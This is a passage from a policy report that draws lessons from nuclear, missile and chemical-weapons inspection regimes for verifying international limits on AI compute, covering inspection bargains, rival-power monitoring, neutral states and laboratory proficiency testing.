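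Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. The strikes followed the IAEA's findings, though the agency did not order them. A state that had to declare all its large data centres would have to consider that it was giving its rivals a list of targets. This need not rule out a deal, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. But the objection is more serious after 2025 than when Baker was writing.

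Rewards for informants cause a related problem. The United States has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran says the offer could tempt IAEA inspectors to spy for Washington. Similarly, if one rival pays for a whistleblower programme to find hidden chips, the other may start to treat every inspector as a possible informant.

### What would states get in return?

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept inspection in return for benefits beyond the promise of a safer world. The treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to sharing equipment and knowledge for it. Members also promise to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. They may not export nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material will be under safeguards, so supply also depends on inspection.

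The bargain is unequal because the treaty lets China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which had all tested nuclear weapons before 1967, keep them. These five states have volunteered to accept some safeguards, partly because other countries feared that inspections would put their own nuclear industries at a disadvantage. Each gives the IAEA a list of facilities, and the agency selects some of them. For 2024, the agency concluded only that the material in the selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use or that the states had withdrawn it as their agreements allow, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

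For AI, the obvious equivalent would be access to chips, which many governments want. A treaty could forbid chip sales to any site outside the inspection system. But this reward could spread the capability the treaty is meant to control. The nuclear bargain has the same flaw, since centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make weapons-grade uranium if a state rearranges them.

A cheaper offer would be access to advanced models running in someone else's data centre. That would spread less computing power, but the supplier could cut off the service at any time, so a government worried about dependence might not value it much.

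Neither offer would mean much to the United States or China, which have their own chips and models. Each country could instead gain the right to inspect the other.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI compute would be easier to verify than nuclear material in one respect. Baker notes that the supply chain for advanced chips is much more concentrated than the one for uranium, so inspectors would have fewer factories to watch. Most of the difficulties arise after the chips are delivered.

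Reactor fuel is typically about 4% uranium-235, and a state has to enrich it much further to make a bomb. Enrichment takes time and special equipment, which gives inspectors a chance to detect it. AI chips need no such conversion, so a data centre can switch from running models for customers to training a forbidden model within hours.

That change can also happen too quickly for periodic counts to detect. An inspector who arrives a month after someone empties a can of plutonium will still find the can empty. But a company with 200,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks without moving any of them, and inspectors would find every chip in its rack at their next visit. They would need a continuous record of the workloads. Baker finds no precedent in nuclear arms control for checking how someone has used a computer.

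*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) objects more broadly that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, whereas no comparable method can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. This is a strong argument against trying to certify that a model is safe, but a weaker one against limits on compute, because chips and their electricity consumption are physical and measurable.

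Nuclear safeguards already apply to many private companies, so inspecting privately owned AI compute would not be entirely new. States have also allowed inspectors and cameras near centrifuges whose designs are secret. In 1998 the IAEA said it knew of no substantiated leak of safeguards information since 1970. But secrets would be harder to protect in a data centre, because the code, data and weights that inspectors would need as evidence are themselves secret, whereas an inspector can weigh a can of uranium without learning how the centrifuge works.

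Inspections would also interrupt business. Taking inventory at a large nuclear plant can take ten inspectors up to two weeks, and the plant usually has to shut down. Baker estimates that inspecting AI chips might cost the world economy 0.006% of annual output in lost work, about three times as much as nuclear inspections do. He assumes that examining one chip puts 100 out of use for a day, and warns that the estimate is extremely rough. The cost would rise quickly if inspectors had to look for much smaller quantities of chips.

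The greatest political difference is who must accept inspection. The IAEA carries out its strictest inspections in states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their facilities to offer. A compute treaty could not exempt its strongest members this way, because the United States and China own most of the capability it would limit. The missile treaties under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other are a closer nuclear precedent for mandatory inspections of the strongest powers.

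## What do inspections between rival powers teach?

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union stationed inspectors at each other's missile plants, while each still had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at the other. A compute agreement would require something similar of the United States and China.

### The factory gates

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, banned a class of land-based missiles that included the Soviet SS-20. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled SS-20s and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters on similar railcars. The most useful difference for telling them apart was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25.

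*INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website, describes how the United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other under the INF treaty. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk and the Soviets to Magna, Utah, where a company had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. The inspectors patrolled the fence and watched the gates but could not enter the plant. At Votkinsk they could weigh, measure and X-ray any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile. Eight times a year they could also look inside an opened canister.

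Eight openings would not have been enough on their own. Suppose the factory shipped 100 missiles a year and ten of them were SS-20s. Inspectors who opened eight at random would have about a 58% chance of finding at least one SS-20. If there were only one, the chance would be 8%. The X-ray machine, CargoScan, was supposed to solve this problem by checking every missile.

CargoScan was not working until March 1990, 21 months after the treaty took effect. Soviet officials objected over X-ray safety and the storage of the magnetic tapes. When a missile left the factory on 1 March, they refused to let the Americans scan it, and the railcar sat under American watch for eight days. The Soviets then moved the missile out, along with two more unscanned missiles, according to FAS. US Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. The US government worried that critics would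 use such incidents to attack the arms treaties it was still negotiating, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). Experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant and agreed on new procedures, and the machine was running by the end of the month.

Inspectors could guard a data centre in much the same way, by counting chips going in and out and tapping the cables that cross the fence, without entering the server halls. The experience at Votkinsk suggests that this can satisfy a rival if negotiators find a measurable difference between what is allowed and what is banned, like those 20 centimetres. But watching the gates would control chips well and models poorly, because a missile had to leave the factory to be of any military use, while a trained model can work for its owner from inside the data centre or leave on a disk in somebody's pocket.

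The right to monitor factory gates under the INF Treaty was also due to expire after 13 years, in 2001, while the missile ban remained in force. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, and first raised the matter with Moscow in 2013, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Russia denied the charge, and the treaty ended in 2019.

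### Testing the instruments first

The two sides quarrelled over CargoScan because they had not settled how to use the machine before the treaty took effect. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, they tested the instruments before agreeing on the terms.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States and the Soviet Union had still not ratified it by 1987. The United States said it could not measure Soviet explosions well enough with seismometers, which record vibrations in the ground. It wanted to use CORRTEX, a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported that in September 1987 the two foreign ministers agreed in principle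 to hold an experiment but could not agree on the method. That December they decided that each side would measure explosions at the other's test site. On the day of the first test, President Reagan said the experiment would use techniques proposed by each side (Reagan Library, 1988).

The first explosion took place in Nevada in August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. Soviet seismometers measured it at 140 kilotons, the planned size. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that the instrument the US preferred had registered an American violation. The US government still declared CORRTEX a success, and the Senate approved the treaty in 1990. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies'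 *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the experiment with making ratification possible. The leader of the Soviet technical team thought the experiment's main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists.

Van der Vink and Paine view the dispute much less favourably, arguing that seismometers were already good enough and that US officials who opposed a complete test ban used the argument over instruments to delay it. CORRTEX works only beside an explosion that the host has announced, so it could not have helped detect secret tests. A former Pentagon official wrote that some of his colleagues saw such limitations as virtues. A government that disliked compute limits could use the same tactic by demanding ever better instruments. The parties to a trial should therefore agree on a deadline and a pass mark before it starts.

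The dispute also shows how a badly calibrated instrument can produce false accusations. The United States had based its seismic formula largely on explosions in Nevada, where hot rock weakens the waves. When analysts applied the formula to an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, they got 300 kilotons. They knew to correct for this in the Soviet Union but used only about half the correction that the data suggested, and the US government spent most of the 1980s accusing Moscow of "likely" violations. Similarly, a power meter calibrated on Nvidia chips could make a compliant data centre full of Huawei chips appear to be in violation.

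Random measurement errors help a cheat less than their size suggests, because the cheat can't predict their direction. With a method that estimated yield to within a factor of two, a 300-kiloton explosion had about one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or less, and the same chance of being measured at 600 or more. Similarly, a 10% error in power readings would not let a data centre safely hide an extra 10% of computing, unless its owner had learned which way the meter tended to err.

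A similar trial for AI could work like this:

1. The United States and China each offer a site with about 1,000 chips of their own make. They use only public models and data, so that there is nothing worth stealing.
2. Each side brings its own network taps and power meters to the other's site. The host examines them first, and the two sides agree who keeps them afterwards.
3. The host carries out about 40 training and inference runs of different sizes. At the rate used in earlier examples, 1,000 chips need about seven hours for 10²² FLOP, so even 40 runs of that size would take less than two weeks.
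4. In some runs the host hides training inside declared inference, without telling the visitors which.
5. The visitors write down their estimates before the host opens its logs.

The first nuclear test took place eight months after the December 1987 agreement. An AI trial might be ready as quickly, since the prototypes by Amodo and Lucid could provide some of the equipment. Its results would go out of date sooner, because new chips and software arrive every year while the rock under a test site stays the same, so the two sides would have to keep repeating the trial. The method has been extended to another field before, when the two countries signed an *Agreement Regarding A Bilateral Verification Experiment and Data Exchange* (1989) for chemical weapons.

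### A green light or a red one

A nuclear test can be detected from far away because it shakes the ground, but ordinary measurements of a warhead would reveal its secret composition. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative. The two governments wanted a way to put plutonium from their weapons programmes under permanent IAEA monitoring. They could not show inspectors the raw readings, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids them to help other states build a bomb.

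Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, says that the participants first looked for a measurement that could not reveal anything secret, and found none. Shea headed the IAEA's office for the project. They decided to use an information barrier, equipment that takes the sensitive measurements out of sight and displays only an agreed result. The prototype, called AVNG, was a large box that worked as follows:

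1. The host puts a closed container into the box. The inspectors never see what is in it.
2. A detector looks for the gamma rays that plutonium gives off.
3. The box compares the amounts of two forms of plutonium. The material counts as weapons-grade if there is at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240.
4. A neutron counter helps to estimate the mass, which the box compares with a minimum agreed for that site.
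5. For each question, a green light means yes and a red light means no. If anyone opens the box during a secret measurement, it shuts down.

Three green lights show that the container holds enough weapons-grade plutonium, but not that the plutonium came from a warhead. The participants had considered checking for warheads but decided this would be too difficult and would put too many secrets at risk.

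The IAEA and host states never finished working out how both could trust the inspection equipment. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) explains the difficulty. If the IAEA supplied the equipment, the host would examine it using secret methods to make sure it did not leak information. If the host rejected it, the IAEA might never learn why or get it back. If the host accepted it, the IAEA would have to make sure nobody had rigged it to show a passing result every time. Inspectors could not check this against the raw readings, because those were secret.

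The participants agreed to design, build and test the equipment together, but the project ended before they could. American and Russian scientists kept working on the box until 2010 and demonstrated it to the satisfaction of Russian security officials. That was the easier half of the problem, because those officials were concerned with protecting secrets. The IAEA would still have had to confirm that the box's lights showed the correct result.

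The project's final report, which Shea quotes, was too generous in finding no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, reports that Shea himself named authentication as an unresolved issue. He and Mayhew agree that the project stopped for political reasons. By late 2001 the two countries were close to agreeing on a model treaty, but the new Bush and Putin administrations were less interested.

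Engineers working on compute verification should therefore start before politicians want a treaty, since the politicians may lose interest before the equipment is ready. Joint design is also a sensible answer to the authentication problem, and Britain and Norway later practised it with mock warheads. The neutral data centre described earlier would be a digital information barrier, but far more complicated than AVNG. AVNG had to check three properties of a piece of metal, whereas the data centre would have to rerun a modern AI model on chips that nobody can fully inspect.

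The Trilateral Initiative's standard of accuracy would also be far too lax for compute. When its participants planned their samples, they assumed that losing about 1% of the monitored material could be strategically important. One per cent of the world's AI chips would be about 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP run in two weeks.

### When the visits stop

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited their long-range nuclear weapons. Twice a year the two countries exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers, warheads and bases, and they notified each other of changes in between. Each could carry out 18 inspections a year. The host could put covers over the warheads on a missile as long as inspectors could still count them, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, so the cloth covers worked as a very simple information barrier.

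The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* reports that talks about restarting them failed and that Russia barred inspectors in August 2022, complaining about its own inspectors' access to American sites. In 2023 Russia suspended the treaty. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* explains that this ended the data exchanges and most notifications as well as the inspections. Washington withheld its own data in response. The treaty expired in February 2026, after almost six years without an inspection. CGSR's *Annotated Bibliography* (2026) summarises a statement from that month in which a senior US official presented the expiry as a reason to move beyond older ideas of arms control.

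The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* quotes the researcher Andrey Baklitskiy as saying that the treaty was suspended "because relations are bad". The suspension did not require a dispute over whether anyone had too many missiles. A crisis over Taiwan could lead to the suspension of a compute agreement in the same way.

Even so, Russia said it would keep to the treaty's main limits after the suspension, and the US government judged that it had probably been under the warhead limit at the end of 2022. Rose Gottemoeller, the treaty's chief American negotiator, argued that satellites and other remote methods still gave the United States a good view of Russian forces. The National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank, called this wishful thinking (NIPP 2023). Its objection has some force, because the US government was not certain that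 Russia had kept to the warhead limit, and satellites can count missile silos but cannot see how many warheads are on each missile.

The New START experience gives some hope that states may keep to a limit for a while after inspections stop. But satellites would help much less with compute, because they cannot show what a data centre is computing. Equipment that keeps recording when inspectors cannot travel would therefore help a compute treaty more than extra visits would. Eighteen visits a year would reach only 1% to 5% of the world's large data centres, if there are between 335 and 1,325 of them.

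### The inspection nobody asks for

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, goes further into private industry than the missile treaties did. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) planned 200 routine inspections of industrial sites in each of 2024 and 2025. At many of these sites, companies make ordinary chemicals unrelated to weapons.

Companies can protect their secrets through managed access, which lets the host limit what inspectors see as long as it makes a reasonable effort to answer their concerns in another way. The host may cover equipment, put away documents, log off its computers and let inspectors choose a few rooms at random. This makes routine inspection of private firms possible on a large scale, which is encouraging for AI. But a chemical plant can log off its computers because the evidence is in its tanks and pipes, while inspectors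 at a data centre would need to check the computers themselves.

The Convention also lets any member demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member state, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

Governments evidently still prefer gentler methods to challenge inspections. No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The OPCW's staff cannot act on their own either, as its head reminded members in OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). In March 2026 France and other countries used a milder procedure, a formal request for clarification, which OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524*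 (2026) mentions.

The OPCW's explanation is that the threats have changed. States have asked for special missions instead, in countries including Syria, Germany, Malaysia and the United Kingdom. This explanation works well for poisonings and attacks but less well for secret production, since the experts who went to Germany and Britain were helping to investigate poisonings, not looking for hidden weapons plants.

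Challenge inspections may also deter cheating so well that nobody needs them. This is hard to test, because the number of inspections would be the same if everyone were afraid to request them. Practical obstacles probably matter less. In May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had still not told the OPCW where inspectors should enter their country, but this looks more like a result of not expecting an inspection than a reason for not requesting one.

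The most convincing explanation is that the accuser has too much to lose. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim innocence, and the accuser's intelligence agencies look foolish. The accused may also demand an inspection in return. This would explain why governments voice suspicions without using the strongest procedure. For example, the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* expresses concern about reported chemical attacks in Sudan and calls on Sudan to publish the findings of its own investigation.

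A compute treaty should give each side a yearly quota of short-notice visits that it can use without giving a reason. The missile treaties did this, so inspectors could work without anyone having to make an accusation. The Federation of American Scientists counts 452 American inspections of various kinds under the INF Treaty, in addition to the permanent monitoring at Votkinsk.

Such visits would still come too late to catch many violations. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can keep a challenge inspection team out of the suspected site for up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country. Chemicals can leave traces in soil and pipes for much longer, but an operator can wipe a chip's memory in minutes. In 108 hours, a million H100-equivalents could also finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with more than a day to spare.

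## What have neutral and small states done in past verification?

In August 1953 Swiss and Swedish officers went to Korea to check that neither side in the war was bringing in new weapons. Their inspections lasted less than three years. Neutral and small states have had better results when they tested instruments, analysed samples or housed inspectors, though these jobs were easier and some of the states were not neutral.

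### Korea, 1953–1956

The Korean armistice of July 1953 allowed each side to replace worn-out armaments, such as tanks and aircraft, with ones of the same type, but not to increase its total. *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) describes how a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was supposed to check this. It had teams at ten ports of entry, five in the North and five in the South, and ten mobile teams to investigate violations reported elsewhere.

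"Neutral" meant only that a country's troops had not fought in Korea. The US-led UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, while North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia, both Soviet satellites. The four delegations started with about 770 people. Each country had one vote on the commission, so the two pairs could block each other.

In North Korea, inspectors had to give two hours' notice before each check and could not see original documents. At the Manpo railway station they examined about four trains a week, and the contents always matched the North Korean figures exactly. At Sinuiju the head of the Swedish delegation saw boxes of apples at one station and scrap metal at another. The North Koreans knew in advance what the inspectors would see, so the sampling formula used earlier did not apply, and checking more trains would have helped little.

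The mobile teams did little better. In October 1953 the UN Command asked for an inspection of the airfield at Uiju, where it believed North Korea had brought in jet fighters hidden in containers. The Polish and Czechoslovak members objected and delayed the visit. When the team arrived, it found no containers. The Swiss member asked for the airfield's flight log to see whether the fighters had arrived before or after the armistice, but the base commander refused. The Czechoslovak members wanted to report that the aircraft had been there during the war. The Swedish and Swiss members would not sign, and the commission made no report.

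Inspections in the South went better at first, although the UN Command was careless with its paperwork. From April 1954 the Command imposed restrictions similar to the North's. The South Korean government considered the commission biased. According to a speaker in a United Nations debate, a South Korean military police chief wrote to the Polish and Czechoslovak members that November, warning them to leave the country within a week.

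On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced that it was suspending the inspections in the South. It accused North Korea of violating the armistice and the commission's Polish and Czechoslovak members of obstruction. By its count, the North had made 162 reports of incoming weapons, none of which mentioned aircraft, while the UN Command had made 1,969 over the same period. In June the commission withdrew its teams from both halves of the country.

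These accusations were largely justified, but the United States also wanted to rearm. In January 1955 its commander in Korea had proposed that Washington drop both the inspections and the limits on weapons. The U.S. Department of State's official history, *U.S. Efforts to Secure the Withdrawal of the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission*, covers the inspections and the introduction of advanced weapons into Korea under one heading. By June 1957 neither side wanted anyone to enforce the ban on new weapons, and that month the UN Command cancelled it as well.

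Sweden and Switzerland were also tired of the job. Sweden's ambassador told the UN in December 1954 that a small country could not easily spare so many qualified people for a task they were unable to carry out. His complaint is relevant to compute verification because 1,000 checking rooms might need 5,000 neutral guards, more than six times the commission's original staff.

The two countries showed some independence. They thought the commission was useless, but when Washington asked them to leave it, they refused because leaving would have damaged their relations with China and the Soviet Union. In 1957, however, they declined to condemn the UN Command for cancelling the weapons ban, saying it was outside the commission's mandate. Poland and Czechoslovakia wanted a condemnation. Each pair took the position that suited the side that had nominated it, and a Chinese negotiator could reasonably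 bring this up today.

A fifth member acceptable to both sides could have broken the tied votes, but North Korea would still have controlled what the inspectors saw. The commission also watched too few places. Jonsson cites a former adviser to the UN Command who wrote that there was strong evidence North Korea had brought in aircraft by other routes. The head of the Swedish delegation thought effective control would need at least a hundred inspection sites.

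The commission still exists. Once it could no longer hinder rearmament, South Korea came to value the commission, as the North already did, as a sign that the armistice held. North Korea dissolved the Czechoslovak delegation in 1993 and forced the Polish one to leave in 1995, but Poland kept its mandate. Poland's delegate joined the Swedes and Swiss at the border in 2007 for the commission's 3,000th meeting, according to Stars and Stripes' *DMZ commission marks 3000th meeting* (2007). The Swedish delegation has contact with the UN Command and South Korea but not with the North, according to *Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission*, a page on a website about Korean medals. The Better Evidence Project at George Mason University credits the commission and its sister body, on which the two armies sat, with helping to contain the conflict for over four decades, but rates their impact as "limited".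 The two armies facing each other across the border probably did more to prevent a war.

### Sweden and the test ban

Sweden had more success with a task that required no power over anyone. In March 1976, when it belonged to neither NATO nor the Warsaw Pact, it submitted two papers on banning all nuclear tests to the disarmament conference in Geneva. One proposed that countries cooperate in monitoring the ban. Other delegations supported the idea, and in July the conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts (Console, *The GSE Story*).

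Scientists from small countries ran the group. Ola Dahlman of Sweden chaired it from 1982 to 1996, according to the Asan Institute's *Asan Plenum*. Frode Ringdal of Norway was its scientific secretary for all of its twenty years, according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna. The group met for the 44th time in May 1996, a few months before governments signed the treaty.

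The group designed an international network for detecting explosions by their vibrations and tested it in a series of trials. Ringdal (1996) reports that the third trial began full operation on 1 January 1995. He considered seismic monitoring the most developed of the treaty's four detection methods, largely because of the group's work. The treaty's designers could therefore start from a system already running.

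The group could make progress because it did not have to accuse anyone. Earthquakes gave the seismologists constant practice, and each country could compare its own recordings with everyone else's. The signals also travel a long way. Dahlman's *A Treaty's Testing Times* explains that 11 hydroacoustic stations, which detect signals travelling through seawater, are enough to monitor the oceans. A data centre gives off no comparable signal from which a foreign scientist could work out what its chips are computing, so a compute group would have to practise on sites that states had agreed to open.

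Norway supplied reliable seismic evidence of nuclear tests even though it was a NATO member rather than a neutral country. In 1968, Norway and the United States agreed to build a large seismic array there, NORSAR, which the United States paid for. After the Cold War, researchers compared the array's recordings with the American and Soviet lists of nuclear tests and found that NORSAR had detected every one, according to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo. Other countries did not have to trust Norway, because they could check its recordings against their own.

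The group's good preparation did not make the politics easier. It worked for two decades before there was a treaty, and the treaty has still not taken effect. A compute group could also start before governments agreed on any limits, but chips change so quickly that a design from its first year would be obsolete long before two decades had passed.

### Norway and the British warhead

Norway later helped Britain with the harder problem of how inspectors could confirm that a state had dismantled a nuclear warhead without learning how it worked. In 2005 Britain offered to cooperate with other countries, and joint research began in 2007, according to the UK-Norway Initiative (2012). Hoibraten (2011) calls it the first collaboration on this subject between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. The two countries started with what they considered the easiest task, following a single warhead.

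Britain and Norway rehearsed the inspection in two stages. In December 2008, on what the UK government describes as a preparatory visit, the inspectors toured the facilities and negotiated with the hosts over what they would be allowed to do. In June 2009 they returned to monitor the dismantlement of a notional warhead. Meanwhile, British and Norwegian engineers built an information barrier of the kind described in the previous section. According to Mykkeltveit (2012), it was meant to be simple and fairly cheap.

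The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help Norway acquire a bomb, so the two countries had to design every procedure for an inspector who must not learn weapon secrets. Working with a second British team would not have imposed this constraint. Engineers from a country without frontier AI companies could play Norway's part in testing equipment for data centres, though they would still need enough expertise to notice when a host was misleading them.

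The initiative produced methods and experienced people, though no disarmament treaty has used its procedures. By 2015 it had added research on what gives inspectors confidence in a result, according to the initiative's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015). NTI reports that Norwegian specialists went on to work in a larger international partnership on disarmament verification. But Britain and Norway are allies with little to gain by deceiving each other, so the exercises were a good test of whether the procedures were workable but a poor test of whether they would withstand a determined cheat.

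### How chemical laboratories earn trust

When OPCW inspectors cannot analyse a sample on site, they send it to laboratories that the organisation has designated in advance. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse each such sample, so one careless or dishonest laboratory cannot determine the result alone. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, the organisation does not publish which laboratories worked on which case. This makes it harder for a government to put pressure on the laboratories.

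Any laboratory in a member state can apply. It must have an accredited quality system and pass regular proficiency tests, in which it identifies chemicals that the organisers have hidden in samples. The samples come with blanks and controls so that the laboratory can tell what was in the material before the chemicals were added (Atas, 2026).

The 58th test ran from October 2025 to March 2026. A South Korean laboratory helped to prepare the samples, which contained seven chemicals, and a Spanish one helped to evaluate the answers. OPCW (2026) published the grades of the 25 regular participants:

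| Grade | Standard | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| A | All seven chemicals identified, with sufficient data | 12 |
| B | Six identified with sufficient data | 8 |
| C | More identified than missed | 3 |
| D | Fewer than half identified | 2 |

The examiners want evidence as well as the right answer. A Hungarian military laboratory named all seven chemicals but received a D because it did not supply enough data for any of them. A laboratory that makes a mistake has to explain what caused it and what the laboratory has done in response before it can take the next test.

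A laboratory needs three A's, or two A's and a B, in its last three tests to win or keep its designation. This rule separates good laboratories from mediocre ones quite sharply. If every test has seven chemicals and a laboratory has a 99% chance of identifying each one, it has a 98% chance of meeting the standard. That falls to 36% if its chance per chemical is 90%, and to about 6% if it is 80%.

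Spiez Laboratory in Switzerland and DSO National Laboratories, a defence research organisation in Singapore, both meet the OPCW's standard for designated laboratories. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), published in March, lists 29 laboratories in 24 states, including four laboratories that are temporarily suspended. Spiez and DSO each received an A in their last three ratings. The August 2024 list for biomedical samples, which are harder to analyse, includes DSO but not Spiez (OPCW, *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples*, 2024). In September 2025, Spiez hosted a workshop for laboratories that support the UN Secretary-General's investigations of alleged chemical and biological attacks (Spiez Laboratory, *UNSGM Designated Laboratories Workshop Report*, 2025).

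Switzerland and Singapore have no special status in this network. China, Russia, Iran and the United States also have designated laboratories, and many of the 29, including Spiez, belong to armed forces or defence ministries. For a biomedical test in 2026, a British defence laboratory helped prepare the samples and a Chinese military laboratory helped evaluate the results, according to OPCW (2025). The OPCW gets reliable results from rival states by testing their laboratories and having them duplicate each other's work. A neutral laboratory is useful as one of the two that analyse a disputed sample, but the system would still work without one.

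### Could AI evaluation laboratories work the same way?

An AI version of the proficiency test could check whether a laboratory is able to recognise forbidden workloads. It might run like this:

1. A laboratory in one country prepares 20 recorded workloads, using public models and data. Thirteen are honest. In the other seven, the declaration is false, for example because training is hidden inside declared inference or because the chips ran a different model from the declared one.
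2. The participating laboratories receive the recordings and declarations, without knowing how many are false.
3. Each laboratory reports which declarations it believes are false and supplies the evidence.
4. A laboratory from a rival country helps to grade the reports. Accusing an honest workload counts as a mistake, as does missing a false one.
5. Laboratories repeat the test every year with new chips and new ways of cheating.

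This should work well for questions about what the chips did, because whoever prepared the workloads knows the answer. It would work less well for judging whether a model is dangerous. Sarin has the same structure in every country, so a chemist can compare an unknown substance with a reference sample. No reference sample exists for a dangerous AI model, and two competent laboratories may get different results from the same model because one asked better questions. Examiners could train harmless models to behave badly in specific ways and see whether the laboratories find out, but passing that test would not prove that a laboratory could find a danger nobody had thought of.

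Sharing samples is also riskier for AI models than for chemicals. Residue from a chemical plant is seldom as valuable as the weights of a leading model, and it can't be stolen once a laboratory has used it up. If a model is sent to two laboratories, a spy could copy it from either one. The second laboratory could instead repeat the analysis inside the neutral data centre described earlier, with its own staff and software. That would protect the model better, but a fault in the data centre's shared equipment could then distort both laboratories' results.

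Keeping the laboratories' identities secret would also be difficult. The OPCW can hide which laboratories it used because it has 29 chemical laboratories to choose from. Few buildings, if any, could keep a frontier model safe from the best intelligence services, so both governments would soon know where the model was. An AI network would probably have to start with recorded workloads, which more laboratories could handle, and leave secret models until later.

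### What Austria gave and gained

Austria has long hosted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Austria, which had no nuclear weapons and belonged to no alliance, invited the agency to Vienna, and the two adopted the *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Republic of Austria* in December 1957. The agency's first headquarters was the Grand Hotel on the Ringstrasse, according to the University of Vienna's *Austria and the IAEA*.

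In the 1970s the Austrian government provided the Vienna International Centre as a permanent home for the IAEA and a UN development agency. Other UN offices moved in from New York and Geneva, according to UNOV's *History of the Vienna International Centre*. Austria later offered space in the same complex to the body preparing for the nuclear test ban, under the terms in CTBTO's *Agreement Between the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Organization*.

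Hosting international organisations costs Austria money for sales tax refunds, rent subsidies and security. The Austrian research institute WIFO believes security is probably the largest expense but finds its full extent almost impossible to estimate. It estimates that the organisations brought in about €785 million in public revenue in 2023, after allowing for their tax exemptions, and has no doubt that the benefits to Austria exceed the costs. Vindobona's *Headquarters Agreement* gives a 2021 estimate of 19,000 jobs and €1.35 billion a year in added value from the organisations. Austria also gained a diplomatic role as a place where the Cold War blocs could meet.

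Austria hosts the IAEA, but the agency's board and staff decide what to inspect and what to conclude, and Austria cannot make Iran admit inspectors. This separation probably helped the arrangement last, since governments that disliked an IAEA finding had no reason to blame Austria.

Vienna's experience hosting the IAEA is an encouraging precedent for a country that wants to host a compute agency's offices, but a weaker one for a neutral data centre. The IAEA keeps confidential information about its members in Vienna, but the United States and the Soviet Union never had to bring their warhead designs there and let each other run tests on them. A country that hosted rivals' AI models would have to protect much more sensitive information, and its security bill could be much higher.

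### Which jobs suit a neutral state?

| Case | Task | Powers | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean commission | Watch for new weapons | Visits to ten ports and some other places, on terms the hosts controlled | Inspections ended in under three years | Obstruction, tied votes, and two sides that wanted to rearm |
| Group of Scientific Experts | Design and test a seismic network | None over any state | A working system by 1995 | Shared signals that every country could check |
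| UK-Norway Initiative | Design and rehearse warhead inspection | Access agreed with the host | Methods and a device that no treaty has used | Two friendly governments and no real warhead |
| OPCW laboratories | Identify chemicals in samples | Analysis of what the OPCW sends | A network of 29 that includes rivals' laboratories | Regular tests and duplicate analysis |
| Austria | House the inspectors | None over inspections | Host of the IAEA since 1957 | Benefits for Austria and no part in the findings |

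The cases weakly support the view that neutral and small states are better at technical preparation, laboratory work and hosting than at policing states that do not want to comply. Korea is the only example of policing, and it was an unusually hard one. The IAEA and the OPCW also struggle with states that refuse access, so the problems in Korea may have come more from the difficulty of policing than from the use of neutral states.

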